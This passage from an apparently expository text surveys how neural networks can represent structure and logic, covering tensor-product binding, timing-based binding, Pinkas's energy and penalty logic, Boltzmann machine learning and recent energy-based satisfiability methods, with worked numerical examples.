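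They thought that one cannot, and gave addition as an example. One correct method is to repeatedly take 1 from the second number and add 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. For 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 this takes a million steps, yet most people find the answer in less than a second, in which time nerve cells can go through only about a hundred sequential steps. The method is therefore too slow for nerve cells, although it is logically faultless. They also argued that conclusions can come from the implementation itself. When similar animals have similar patterns of activation, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically generalize this to gorillas. This guess from similarity is useful, but it isn't valid in classical logic.

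Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected more simply that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. They examine networks in which each concept has its own unit, show that these lack structure, and extend the result to all networks. But they agree that a network can implement a Turing machine, whose representations do have structure. Their argument would apply to such networks too, so it must contain a mistake.

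David Chalmers traced the mistake to the assumption that a concept always has the same place in a network. On a Turing machine's tape, the symbol for a concept can occupy different squares at different times, so it can take different roles. A network can do something similar with distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern across many units and each unit is part of many patterns.

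Fodor and Pylyshyn had said in a footnote that distributed patterns make no difference to their objection. Lormand thought this was true only if every pattern has its own units. If "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are two patterns on the same units, a network that can hold one already has the units for the other. It still needs weights that make both patterns available and usable.

### Binding by multiplication

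Paul Smolensky showed how to construct such patterns in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. Roles and fillers are both vectors, here lists of activations. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and assigns each product to a separate unit. The resulting grid is called the tensor product. The sum of the grids for all its bindings represents the whole structure.

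Let John be (1, 0), Mary (0, 1), the lover role (1, 0) and the beloved role (0, 1). Binding John to the lover role puts a 1 in the top left corner of the grid, and binding Mary to the beloved role puts a 1 in the bottom right.

| | "John loves Mary": column 1 | column 2 | "Mary loves John": column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two sentences have different grids, but a network that merely activated the parts would represent them identically, because in both the fillers add up to (1, 1) and so do the roles.

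The network retrieves the lover by multiplying each row by the lover vector, number by number, and adding up the products. For "John loves Mary", row 1 gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and row 2 gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for John. For "Mary loves John", the same calculation gives (0, 1), the vector for Mary. Using the beloved vector instead retrieves the person who is loved.

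With these numbers, the top left unit is active only when John is the lover, like the JOHN-SUBJECT unit that Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed. But its activation comes from multiplying a vector for John by a vector for the role, and any filler vector can be multiplied by any role vector, so a network that can represent "John loves Mary" this way also has the units for "Mary loves John".

The units also need not stand for single pairs. Suppose the lover role is (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved role is (0.8, −0.6). The grid for "John loves Mary" then has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and every unit helps represent the sentence. Reading out the lover gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 for the first row and 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 for the second, which is again the pattern for John.

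The readout is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles, meaning that multiplying them number by number and adding the products gives zero. If the lover role were (1, 0) and the beloved role (0.6, 0.8), the answer would be (1, 0.6), or John with a strong trace of Mary. A different readout vector, (1, −0.75), would remove the trace. A readout vector that does this exists whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Penn's lecture slides, *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, pair the right-angle condition with Hebbian learning and the weaker condition with the Widrow-Hoff rule, another name for the delta rule.

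Hebb's rule also multiplies two activations. A Hebbian link between John and Mary is the same for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", because both people are active in each. Multiplying John by the lover role gives a different result for each sentence, because John is the lover only in the first. So the mathematics of association can represent structure, provided something has already assigned the roles.

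In Smolensky's system, the designer chooses the roles and usually the vectors, and wires the units that multiply them. Smolensky derived a procedure that learns good vectors for the roles, but the roles themselves must be given in advance. He defended specifying this structure by hand, arguing that the learning methods of the time were too weak to discover linguistic structure and that even a learned representation would need a theory to explain it. Decades later, researchers found forms of binding that language models had learned from text.

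The grids grow quickly as sentences are nested more deeply. If each filler is a vector of n numbers and each role a vector of m, one binding takes n × m units. To represent "Bill believes that John loves Mary", the network must bind the whole grid for "John loves Mary" to the role of the thing believed, which multiplies the size by m again. At depth d the total is n × mᵈ. With 100 numbers in each vector, that is 10,000 units at depth one, a million at depth two and 100 million at depth three.

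Storing even two simple facts together can require an extra level of binding. The grids for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bill" have the same sum as those for "John loves Bill" and "Mary loves Mary", since in both cases the lovers are John and Mary and the beloveds are Mary and Bill. Binding each fact to another role, such as "first fact" or "second fact", keeps the facts separate but multiplies the size of the representation again. Smolensky also allowed for a network of fixed size, which gradually loses accuracy as structures grow.

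Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, keep the size fixed by compressing each grid. They sum the numbers along each diagonal, wrapping around at the edges. The two grids in the table become (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are still different. A compressed structure is the same size as a single filler, so it can fill a role in a larger structure without making the network grow.

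With long vectors, reading out a role gives only a noisy approximation of its filler, so a separate memory has to replace that approximation with the closest vector it has stored. Hopfield's pattern completion can do this. The designer usually picks the vectors at random and fixes the binding operation in advance, so only the contents of the memory are left to learn.

### Chalmers's experiment

A structured representation is of little use if a network can only take it apart again. Chalmers tested whether a network could learn to operate on the whole pattern directly. The task was to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". Each sentence follows from the other, so the change is a small inference that depends on form. Five possible words for each of the subject, verb and object gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

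Chalmers first needed a compact code for the sentences, and used Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory design. It has 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. The inputs hold three items of 13 numbers each, and at first each item is a word, represented by a single active unit. Backpropagation trains the network to reproduce its inputs as outputs. Because all the information must pass through the 13 hidden units, their activations become a compressed code for the three items. That code can then serve as one of the three items at the next level, so the network can encode phrases within sentences. The network learned to encode and decode all 250 sentences.

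A second network, with 13 inputs, 13 hidden units and 13 outputs, then learned to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive form. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. Training from passive to active also gave 100% accuracy on new sentences.

Memorising 75 separate pairs would not explain how the network got the other 50 right. The second network also never extracted John, Michael or the verb from the code. The networks learned both the code and the transformation, but Chalmers supplied the tree structure of each sentence, which determined the order of encoding.

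The test was not very demanding, however. The second network was trained on 60% of all possible sentences. Chalmers acknowledged that people need much less, so he did not present it as a model of human learning. The first network was trained on every sentence, including those in the test. A random 75 of 125 sentences will almost certainly contain every name in every role, so the experiment tested new combinations of familiar names in familiar roles.

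Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples also require understanding a name in a new role. Someone who has heard of the girl only as the person John loves can still understand that the girl loves John. This is particularly difficult for a network with a separate output unit for each name in each role. If the girl is never the lover in training, the correct value for her lover unit is zero in every example, so training can only teach the network to keep that unit off.

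### Fodor and McLaughlin's rejoinder

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, reprinted from 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argued that tensor products do not solve the problem. One of their objections was that a tensor product does not really contain its parts. They counted a symbol as a classical part only if it is present whenever the whole is, as "A" is on the tape whenever "A and B" is. Even when all the tensor product's units are active, the vector for John appears only when the network reads it out. They argued that a vector that isn't present cannot cause anything, so the network's operations cannot respond to it.

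Chalmers's second network is a counterexample to the general claim. Its outputs depended on who was the subject and who was the object, although neither appeared separately in the code. Lormand, however, compared such codes to abbreviations that save space on a blackboard but that people must write out in full before reasoning with them. To plan breakfast, a system that has stored "there is a cup with coffee and white sugar" in such a code would have to recover the cup and its contents and keep track of how they are related. Chalmers showed that a network can perform one formal step without this expansion, but not that it can carry out longer reasoning without it.

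Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic. They regarded systematicity as a law of psychology and wanted to know why minds have to be systematic. Smolensky's architecture didn't explain this, they argued, because it would also let someone build a network that can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can represent the last of the Mohicans.

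Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. The relevant question is whether normal development reliably produces a systematic mind, and Chalmers conceded that connectionists could not yet explain this. Hadley, a researcher at Simon Fraser University, doubted that any existing network would do better than Smolensky's if the objection was sound. But a classical architecture fails the same test, as the grammar with separate classes for subjects and objects shows, so the objection is too strong to favour either side. The reasonable part of the objection is the demand to show that ordinary training leads to systematic behaviour, and not just that suitable weights exist.

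Part of the dispute was about words. Aydede argued in *Language of Thought* that whether the parts are explicitly present is a detail of implementation, and that Smolensky's or Chalmers's networks are classical systems of a new and interesting kind if they satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn's two-part definition. This makes the debate hard to settle by experiment, because one side can call a successful network a refutation of the classical view and the other can call it an implementation. Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* that they knew of no major defender of the classical view who had conceded in print that networks had met the challenge. Fodor (1997) still rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, describing its vectors as encodings of classical trees.

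### Binding by timing

Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, used timing to keep track of roles. The 1993 journal version starts from the observation that people draw many everyday inferences as quickly as reflexes, although nerve cells are slow. In their model, units fire in a repeating rhythm, and a person fills a role when the units for the person and the role fire at the same moment in each cycle.

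The rule from the opening example, that if x wronged y then y has a complaint against x, illustrates this. Its premise has two roles, "wrongdoer" and "victim", and its conclusion has two, "accused" and "complainant". The rule consists of two one-way connections, from wrongdoer to accused and from victim to complainant. In a network with a 25-millisecond cycle, for example, "Audrey wronged Max" is represented when the units for Audrey and wrongdoer fire at the start of each cycle and the units for Max and victim fire 5 milliseconds later.

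| Time in the cycle | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Audrey, wrongdoer | Audrey, accused |
| 5 ms | Max, victim | Max, complainant |

The wrongdoer unit fires in Audrey's time slot and makes the accused unit fire in that slot too. In the same way, the victim unit makes the complainant unit fire in Max's slot. The network now represents that Max has a complaint against Audrey. If Max had wronged Audrey, the wrongdoer unit would have fired in Max's slot and the victim unit in Audrey's, and the same two connections would have led the network to represent that Audrey has a complaint against Max.

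The connections contain nothing about Audrey or Max, so the rule applies to anyone who has a unit. The time slot acts as a variable. Because the connections run one way, the network doesn't infer a wrong from a complaint, but it also doesn't support modus tollens. The conclusion can serve as a premise for another rule. For example, two more connections can encode the rule that the accused owes the complainant an apology. They pass the time slots on, and the network infers that Audrey owes Max an apology.

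The rhythm limits how many people or things the network can reason about at once. If slots must be 5 milliseconds apart to avoid confusion, a 25-millisecond cycle has room for five. A faster rhythm or less precise firing leaves room for fewer. Sougné developed a related model in which these two factors limit human reasoning, and reported an experiment whose results seemed to fit the model.

Depth is limited too, because timing errors accumulate from step to step, and long chains break down unless something restores the timing. Suppose each connection adds a random error with a standard deviation of about 1 millisecond, and a unit that fires more than 2.5 milliseconds early or late falls outside its slot. After one step, about one firing in 80 is outside its slot. After six steps, the standard deviation has grown to about 2.4 milliseconds, and roughly three firings in ten are outside.

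A third limit, similar to the problem with adding grids, is that one set of units can't represent two facts about the same relation at once. To represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bill", the lover unit would have to fire in John's and Mary's slots, and the beloved unit in Mary's and Bill's. The firing pattern would then not show who loves whom, so the network needs a separate set of units for each fact. This matters for logic because many chains of reasoning use one relation repeatedly, as in the turtles and Ferraris example.

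The associations in this model are connections that its designers wired by hand to encode rules and stored facts. The model therefore shows that a network of simple units can apply a rule with variables, but not how it could learn one.

LISA, a model of analogy that John Hummel and Keith Holyoak presented in 1997, also binds by timing but uses some Hebbian learning. Its units for people and relations connect to units for their features, so different kinds of loving, for example, share some feature units. When LISA processes "John loves Mary", the units for John and the lover role fire together, alternating with those for Mary and the beloved role. Other units store each binding in long-term memory, so that it lasts when nothing is firing.

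Suppose that memory also contains "Bill loves Sally". The features of the lover role activate both lovers, so John's unit and Bill's unit tend to fire together, and a Hebbian rule strengthens a temporary connection between them. The same happens with Mary and Sally. Hebbian learning, which could not distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", can now match the people in one situation to those in the other because the timing already keeps their roles apart. Hummel and Holyoak supplied the propositions, the features and the binding units by hand, but LISA learned the correspondences. These can suggest that what is true of John is also true of Bill, though an analogy does not guarantee this.

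## From 1991: logical rules as low-energy states of a network

Shastri and Ajjanagadde's one-way connections could not support modus tollens, while the two-way connections in Hopfield's network allowed both valid and invalid inferences. In 1991 the computer scientist Gadi Pinkas showed that two-way networks can nevertheless represent any rule of propositional logic.

A logical formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. In *Symmetric Neural Networks and Propositional Logic Satisfiability*, Pinkas (1991) constructed, for every satisfiable formula, an energy function whose lowest-energy states are exactly the assignments that make the formula true. Pinkas also proved the converse, that the lowest-energy states of any symmetric network are the satisfying assignments of some formula.

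### A rule as a penalty

The construction assigns a penalty to breaking a rule. Let A be 1 if it is raining and B be 1 if the street is wet, with each 0 otherwise. The rule "If A then B" is broken only when A is 1 and B is 0. The penalty A(1 − B) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other three.

| A (rain) | B (wet) | "If A then B" | E = A(1 − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | holds | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | holds | 0 |
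| 1 | 0 | fails | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | holds | 0 |

Clamping A at 1 leaves E = 1 − B, which is lowest when B is 1, so the network settles on B = 1, a wet street (modus ponens). Clamping B at 0 leaves E = A, which is lowest when A is 0, so the network settles on A = 0, no rain (modus tollens). Clamping B at 1 or A at 0 makes the energy 0 whatever the other value is, so the network now does not make the two invalid inferences, from a wet street to rain and from no rain to a dry street.

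The energy multiplies out to A − AB. The term −AB is an ordinary two-way connection with a weight of 1, which lowers the energy when both units are active. The term A is a bias of −1 on the rain unit. A bias is a constant input to a unit, equivalent to a connection from another unit that is always active. For the converse rule, "if B then A", the energy is B − AB. The connection is the same, but the bias of −1 is now on the wet-street unit, so the biases determine the rule's direction. Hopfield's network had no biases in the earlier example, which is why it could not represent a rule differently from its converse. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) had already pointed this out in a footnote to *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, where a network loses two points if A is true and regains them if B is also true.

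The energy of a knowledge base with several rules is the sum of their penalties. A state with an energy of 0 breaks no rule, but this shows only that the state is possible. If the network is clamped to a wet street, it may settle in a state with rain, even though rain doesn't follow from a wet street. To test whether a conclusion follows, one can clamp the premises and the negation of the conclusion. The conclusion follows if no state then has an energy of 0. With rain clamped on and wetness clamped off, the energy is 1, so rain without a wet street is impossible under the rule.

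### Why some rules need a hidden unit

The rule "if A and B, then C" fails only when A and B are 1 and C is 0, so its penalty is AB(1 − C), or AB − ABC. The term ABC multiplies three activations, but a connection joins only two units.

No choice of weights and biases among A, B and C avoids this. If the energy has only pairwise and single-unit terms, the energies of the four states with an odd number of active units add up to the same total as those of the four with an even number. The rule allows seven of the eight states, so those seven would have to share the lowest energy. The two totals would then be equal only if the eighth state had that energy too, so the network would not exclude any state.

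A hidden unit h solves the problem with the energy AB + h(2 − A − B − C). If A, B and C are all active, the bracket is −1, so activating h lowers the energy by 1 and cancels the 1 from AB. If A and B are active without C, the bracket is 0, and the penalty of 1 remains. In the other six states of A, B and C, the lowest energy is 0. Each term now involves at most two units. Pinkas proved that hidden units can replace higher-order terms in general.

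### What the reverse direction is worth

Any finite network has at least one lowest-energy state, and joining descriptions of those states with "or" gives a formula. The four-unit Hopfield network that stored (+1, +1, −1, −1) has two lowest-energy states, the pattern and its reversal. Its formula is true when the first two units agree, the last two agree, and the two pairs differ.

If every network of this kind has a logical description, having one doesn't distinguish a network that reasons well from one that reasons badly. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) similarly argues that, for encodings of logic in general, one could say that every network represents every body of knowledge unless there is some principled link between the logic and the data.

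### Learning the rule from rain

So far a designer has chosen the weights. Whether co-activation could produce them depends on the learning rule and on the weather in the network's training examples.

Ackley and colleagues' Boltzmann machine is a Hopfield network with noise. Each unit adds its bias to the weights from its active neighbours, and if the total is z, it becomes active with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%. If the network runs for long enough, the probability of finding it in a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E), so states with lower energy occur more often.

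Learning changes the weight between two units by Δw = η(p_data − p_free), where p_data is the fraction of the time that both units are active while the visible units are clamped to the values in the examples, and p_free is the same fraction when the network runs with nothing clamped. The p_data term is Hebb's rule. The p_free term subtracts the co-activation that the network already produces on its own, so the weight stops changing when the two fractions match. Hinton (2007) explains in *Boltzmann Machines* that the biases follow the same formula, with the activity of one unit in place of the co-activation of two.

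As a worked illustration, suppose the street stayed dry on one of the 20 rainy days in the opening example, perhaps because the shower was very light.

| | Street wet | Street dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 19 | 1 |
| No rain | 10 | 70 |

With all weights and biases at zero, the free-running network spends a quarter of its time in each state. Its co-activation is 0.25 and the record's is 0.19, so the weight at first falls. The biases fall too, because rain and wetness are less common in the record than in the network. Once they have fallen far enough, the network's co-activation drops below 0.19 and the weight starts to rise. If both units are visible, learning has no poor local optimum to get stuck in, and it ends with the values that reproduce the table:

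- weight: ln((19 × 70)/(1 × 10)) = ln(133), or about 4.89
- bias on rain: ln(1/70), or about −4.25
- bias on wetness: ln(10/70), or about −1.95

Clamping the rain unit on gives the wet-street unit a total input of 4.89 − 1.95 = 2.94, so it is active with probability 0.95. Clamping the wet-street unit on gives the rain unit a total input of 4.89 − 4.25 = 0.64, so it is active with probability 0.66. One symmetric weight, learned from co-activation, therefore supports a strong inference from rain to a wet street and a weak one from a wet street to rain. The bias on rain nearly cancels the weight here, whereas in the hand-built rule the cancellation is exact.

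If the record has no exceptions, as in the original 100 days, the formula for the weight divides by zero, and both the weight and the negative bias on rain grow without limit. Ackley and colleagues noticed that weights must become infinite whenever some pattern never occurs. They avoided this by occasionally flipping values in the training examples at random, which in effect gives every rule exceptions. So learned association can approach a strict rule but never reach it with finite weights.

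### The effect of base rates

The learned network has a second problem, which more data would not fix. The conditional only divides states into allowed and forbidden ones, but the learned energy also ranks the allowed states by how common they are. With wetness clamped on, the energy is about 1.30 with rain on and 1.95 with rain off. If the network settles into its lowest-energy state, it infers that it is raining, which is affirming the consequent. With rain clamped off, it infers that the street is dry, which is also invalid. Removing the one exception changes neither result, because rain had fallen on most of the wet days, and most days without rain were dry.

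When the allowed states are equally common, this difference disappears, and even plain Hebbian learning can produce the rule. *Logic Mining Using Neural Networks* (2008) considers events that occur at random and equally often, except that C always occurs when D does. For example, the training cases could be one each of rain with a wet street, no rain with a wet street, and no rain with a dry street, with values of +1 and −1 as in Hopfield's network. Adding up the products of the two values gives a weight of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 between rain and wetness. If each bias is treated as a connection from a unit that is always active, Hebb's rule sets it to the sum of the unit's own values, which is −1 for rain and +1 for wetness.

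| Clamped | Input to the other unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 + 1 = 2 | wet |
| Dry street | −1 − 1 = −2 | no rain |
| Wet street | 1 − 1 = 0 | open |
| No rain | −1 + 1 = 0 | open |

These are the right answers. Wan Abdullah had found a translation between logic and energy independently of Pinkas, and *Logic Learning in Hopfield Networks* (Wan Abdullah, 2008) states the general result that Hebbian learning from events governed by certain rules is equivalent to wiring in those rules. But on the original 100 days, the weight is 80 and the biases are −60 on rain and −40 on wetness. A wet street then gives the rain unit a net input of 80 − 60 = 20, and the network wrongly infers that it is raining.

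One could instead keep the Boltzmann machine's probabilities and accept a conclusion only if its probability is above some cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.9, the learned network makes both valid inferences (0.95 and 0.99) and neither invalid one (0.66 and 0.875). But someone has to choose the cut-off, and in another climate the probability of an invalid inference could exceed it.

### Learning hidden units

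Rules such as "if A and B, then C" also require hidden units, and Ackley and colleagues' formula works for hidden units without modification. In one test, two groups of four visible units were connected only through two hidden units. One unit was active in each group, in the same position in both, so the hidden units had to develop a different two-digit code for each of the four positions. The network succeeded in all 250 runs, taking a median of 110 learning cycles and at most 1,810. With eight positions and three hidden units, it found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs and seven codes in the other four.

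This is good evidence that co-activation can shape useful hidden units, but only in small networks. Hinton notes that large networks can take a long time to reach equilibrium, especially when their weights are large. This is a problem for logic because nearly strict rules need large weights. Pinkas (1993), in *Representing and Learning Propositional Logic in Symmetric Connectionist Networks*, gave a different algorithm, which learns a representation of an unknown formula from examples of assignments that satisfy it.

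### Penalty logic

If breaking a rule only raises a network's energy, some rules can raise it more than others. Pinkas (1991), in *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, developed this idea into penalty logic, in which each formula has a numerical penalty for violating it. A state's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the formulas it violates, and the preferred states are those with the lowest total. Pinkas proved that every symmetric network can be described in penalty logic and that every set of formulas with penalties has a corresponding network.

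Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) work through one of Pinkas's examples in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*. Richard Nixon was a Republican and a Quaker, and these two facts have penalties of 1,000. Republicans tend not to be pacifists and Quakers tend to be pacifists, with penalties of 10 each. Once Nixon's unit is on, the lowest-penalty states keep both facts and break one of the tendencies. The penalty is 10 whether or not Nixon is a pacifist, so the two answers tie. Raising the penalty on the Quaker rule to 11 would make the network's lowest-penalty state one in which Nixon is a pacifist.

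In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every conclusion, so a single contradiction makes a knowledge base useless. Penalty logic can still draw useful conclusions from contradictory premises because some states have lower penalties than others. However, its inference is nonmonotonic, meaning that new premises can overturn earlier conclusions. Suppose "if it rains, the street is wet" has a penalty of 10 and "if there is an awning, the street is not wet" has a penalty of 20. Given rain alone, the network infers that the street is wet. Given rain and an awning, a wet street has a penalty of 20 and a dry one has a penalty of 10, so the network no longer infers that the street is wet.

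Penalties also add up, so a rule with a penalty of 1,000 can be outweighed by 101 opposing rules with penalties of 10 each. To make a rule strict, a designer has to give it a penalty larger than the combined penalties that could count against it.

### Proofs as patterns

None of these formulas has variables. Pinkas addressed first-order logic in *Constructing Proofs in Symmetric Networks* by having the network search for a whole proof instead of a state of the world.

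The proofs use resolution, a rule that combines two clauses by cancelling a letter that appears in one and is negated in the other. For example, "A" and "not A or D" give D. Pinkas illustrates this with a proof of D from four given clauses, listing the conclusion first.

| Line | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | lines 2 and 3, cancelling A |
| 2 | A | given |
| 3 | not A or D | lines 4 and 5, cancelling C |
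| 4 | not C or D | given |
| 5 | not A or C or D | lines 6 and 7, cancelling B |
| 6 | not B or D | given |
| 7 | not A or B or C | given |

The network has a row of units for each line of the table. Other units record whether a line is given, copied from another line or the result of resolution. The constraints are logical formulas, which Pinkas translates into energy. One constraint is that a line obtained by resolution must contain everything in the next two lines except the cancelled letter. A user clamps D in the first row, and the rest of the network settles. If there is a proof within the available number of lines, every lowest-energy state represents one. Otherwise, the lowest-energy states indicate that there is no proof of that length.

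To handle variables, the network has a pool of general-purpose units, which Pinkas calls instances, and temporarily assigns them to predicates, functions and constants. Other units record which instance fills which slot of another, such as the lover's slot in "loves". Two expressions match if the network can use the same instance for both without violating a constraint. A proof can use one rule several times, which Shastri and Ajjanagadde's timing scheme allowed only with separate copies of the rule's units.

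A designer has to set the maximum proof length, k, in advance. Without this limit the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can always determine whether a proof exists. The network grows linearly with the size of the knowledge base but with the cube of k, so allowing proofs ten times as long can require about a thousand times as many connections. Pinkas works out the propositional version in detail, only sketches the first-order version, and reports no simulations of either.

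Still, the design lets a network chain rules to a fixed depth and provides a form of variable binding. A state that violates no constraint is a valid proof however the network reached it, and anyone can check the proof line by line. Failure to find a proof is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the network may have settled in a local energy minimum.

### Getting stuck

The main practical weakness of the approach is that the network can stop in the wrong state. Pinkas's theorem concerns the lowest energy overall, but a network that only moves to lower-energy states can end in a local minimum, where switching any single unit would not lower the energy.

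A network with symmetric connections can fail to follow even a short chain of rules, because nothing in it pushes activity from premise to conclusion. Suppose the rules are "if it rains, the street is wet" and "if the street is wet, shoes get wet", with rain clamped on and the street and shoes initially dry. This state breaks the first rule, so its energy is 1. Making the street wet satisfies the first rule but breaks the second, so the energy stays at 1. Making only the shoes wet doesn't lower it either. A network whose units switch only when the energy falls therefore stays in the initial state, although the correct answer has an energy of 0. If the units choose at random whenever both values have the same energy, the network eventually reaches the answer, but the time this takes grows roughly with the square of the number of rules in the chain.

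Boltzmann machines can escape local minima because their units sometimes switch to a state that raises the energy. Annealing starts with a lot of this noise and slowly reduces it. In principle, a slow enough annealing schedule finds the lowest energy. But Pinkas and Dechter note in *Improving Connectionist Energy Minimization* that such a schedule is hard to find, and that in practice networks are not guaranteed to succeed even in exponential time.

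Pinkas and Dechter found a better method for networks without loops, such as the chain about rain and shoes. Starting from the ends, each unit computes the lowest energy possible for the part of the network behind it, first with the next unit on, then with it off. Once these results reach a central unit, it takes the value that gives the lowest total energy, and the other units then set their values in turn, moving back outwards. The time needed grows in proportion to the size of the network. Pinkas and Dechter also proved that no method in which every unit follows the same procedure can guarantee finding the lowest energy in a network with loops.

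The difficulty is partly in logic itself. Deciding whether a propositional formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, which means an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Pinkas's translation is quick, so finding the lowest energy is at least as hard. Unless P equals NP, which nobody has settled, no network or other computer can find the lowest energy in polynomial time in every case.

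### Logical Boltzmann Machines

Researchers later returned to the idea using a simpler network, the restricted Boltzmann machine. Its connections run only between visible and hidden units, which makes learning much faster. In 2023 Tran and d'Avila Garcez, in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, showed how to translate any propositional formula into such a network. They call the result a Logical Boltzmann Machine.

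They first rewrite the formula as a list of alternatives, no two of which can be true together. "If A then B" becomes "A and B, or not A". Each alternative gets a hidden unit. The unit for "A and B" has a weight of 1 to both A and B and a bias of −1.5, so its input is positive only when both are on. The unit for "not A" has a weight of −1 to A and a bias of 0.5. Each allowed state favours exactly one hidden unit and has an energy of −0.5, while A without B (rain with a dry street) favours neither and has an energy of 0. If A is clamped off, B should be on about half the time, which is sensible because the rule doesn't determine B when A is false.

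Tran and d'Avila Garcez tested the search on formulas that require every letter in one group to be true and at least one letter in another group to be true. With 20 letters in the first group and 10 in the second, there are about a billion possible assignments, of which 1,023 satisfy the formula. The network found them all after about 7.5 million samples, under 0.75% of the number of possible assignments. Every sample it accepted was correct. The task was easier than the small percentage makes it look, because the formula directly states the values of 20 letters. An ordinary program could fill those in and list the combinations of the other 10.

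They solved random satisfiability problems with up to about 200 variables by combining the energy with standard optimisation methods. In the 2025 account, Tran and colleagues put the limit at about 100. The network's own sampling often got stuck above 40 variables, and following the slope of the energy tended to fail above 20. Both papers acknowledge that ordinary symbolic solvers are far better. By 2025, solvers for the related problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible could handle millions of variables.

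The stronger argument for these networks is that they can start from rules and then learn from data. Tran and d'Avila Garcez compared theirs with three other systems: Aleph, a program that learns symbolic rules; CILP++, a neural network built from if-then rules; and a restricted Boltzmann machine that started without rules. The tasks concerned mutation-causing molecules, chess endgames, relations within a university department and four properties of Alzheimer's drugs. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

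| Data set | Aleph | CILP++ | Without rules | Logical Boltzmann Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations | 80.85 | 91.70 | 95.55 | **96.28** |
| Chess | 99.60 | 98.42 | 99.70 | **99.80** |
| University | 84.91 | 70.01 | 89.14 | **89.43** |
| Drugs: amine | 78.71 | 78.99 | **79.13** | 78.25 |
| Drugs: acetyl | **69.46** | 65.47 | 62.93 | 66.82 |
| Drugs: memory | 68.57 | 60.44 | 68.54 | **71.84** |
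| Drugs: toxicity | 80.50 | 81.73 | 82.71 | **84.95** |

The Logical Boltzmann Machine was best on five of the seven. But in the first three rows, its lead over the network without rules was less than one percentage point and within the margin of error. The rules made a clearer difference for three of the drug properties, adding two to four points.

This training could change every weight, including those that encoded the rules. This let data correct a mistaken rule, but it also removed the guarantee that came with the translation. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that rules built into a network this way may disappear as training continues.

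### Learning one clause at a time

More recent methods learn the penalty for a single constraint and then add up the penalties across constraints. Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, applied this to 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses with three literals each. As *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes, they trained an energy function on individual clauses, with an objective that raises the energy of assignments that violate the clause. The training therefore includes forbidden cases as well as allowed ones, unlike that of a network trained only on observations of the weather.

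They pose a new problem by applying the same function to every clause and adding the results. The function works for whichever letters occupy the clause's three places, so the binding comes from the description of the problem. The training problems had 10 to 20 variables, and the tests included problems with 50 variables and 218 clauses. Larger problems need more terms in the sum but no retraining.

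Even when each penalty is good, their sum can have many local minima. Oarga and Du's search keeps a population of candidate solutions. It makes more copies of the low-energy candidates, adds noise, and moves each candidate toward lower energy, gradually reducing the noise. The search can apply more computation to harder problems by using more candidates.

*Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (2026) tries to improve the landscape itself by giving each constraint a convex, or bowl-shaped, energy function. The sum of these functions is also convex, so it has no local minimum above the lowest one. However, the constraint "exactly one of A and B" has two solutions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both are at the bottom of a convex bowl, so is the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), where A and B are each neither true nor false. Following the slope of the energy is then not enough to choose between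 the two solutions.

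## From 1991: reasoning with exceptions, and what Hebbian learning does to it

Birds typically fly, but penguins are birds and do not. Most people accept both statements, although in classical logic a single penguin refutes "all birds fly". Penalty logic, which Pinkas published in 1991, handles such cases by letting a heavier rule outweigh a lighter one. In the same year, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991) asked in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* whether the conclusions that a network draws and withdraws in this way follow laws of their own, and found that for most networks they seem to. Logicians later proved this for particular classes of network, and then asked what happens to the exceptions when such a network learns by Hebb's rule.

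### Patterns as propositions

A four-unit network is enough to show the idea. Each unit becomes active when its input reaches a threshold of 1, and the weights are as follows.

| From | To bird | To flies |
|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 1 | 0 |
| penguin | 1 | −1 |
| bird | | 1 |

Clamping the sparrow unit on activates the bird unit, which activates the flies unit. Clamping the penguin unit on also activates bird, but flies then receives 1 from bird and −1 from penguin. The total is 0, so flies stays off.

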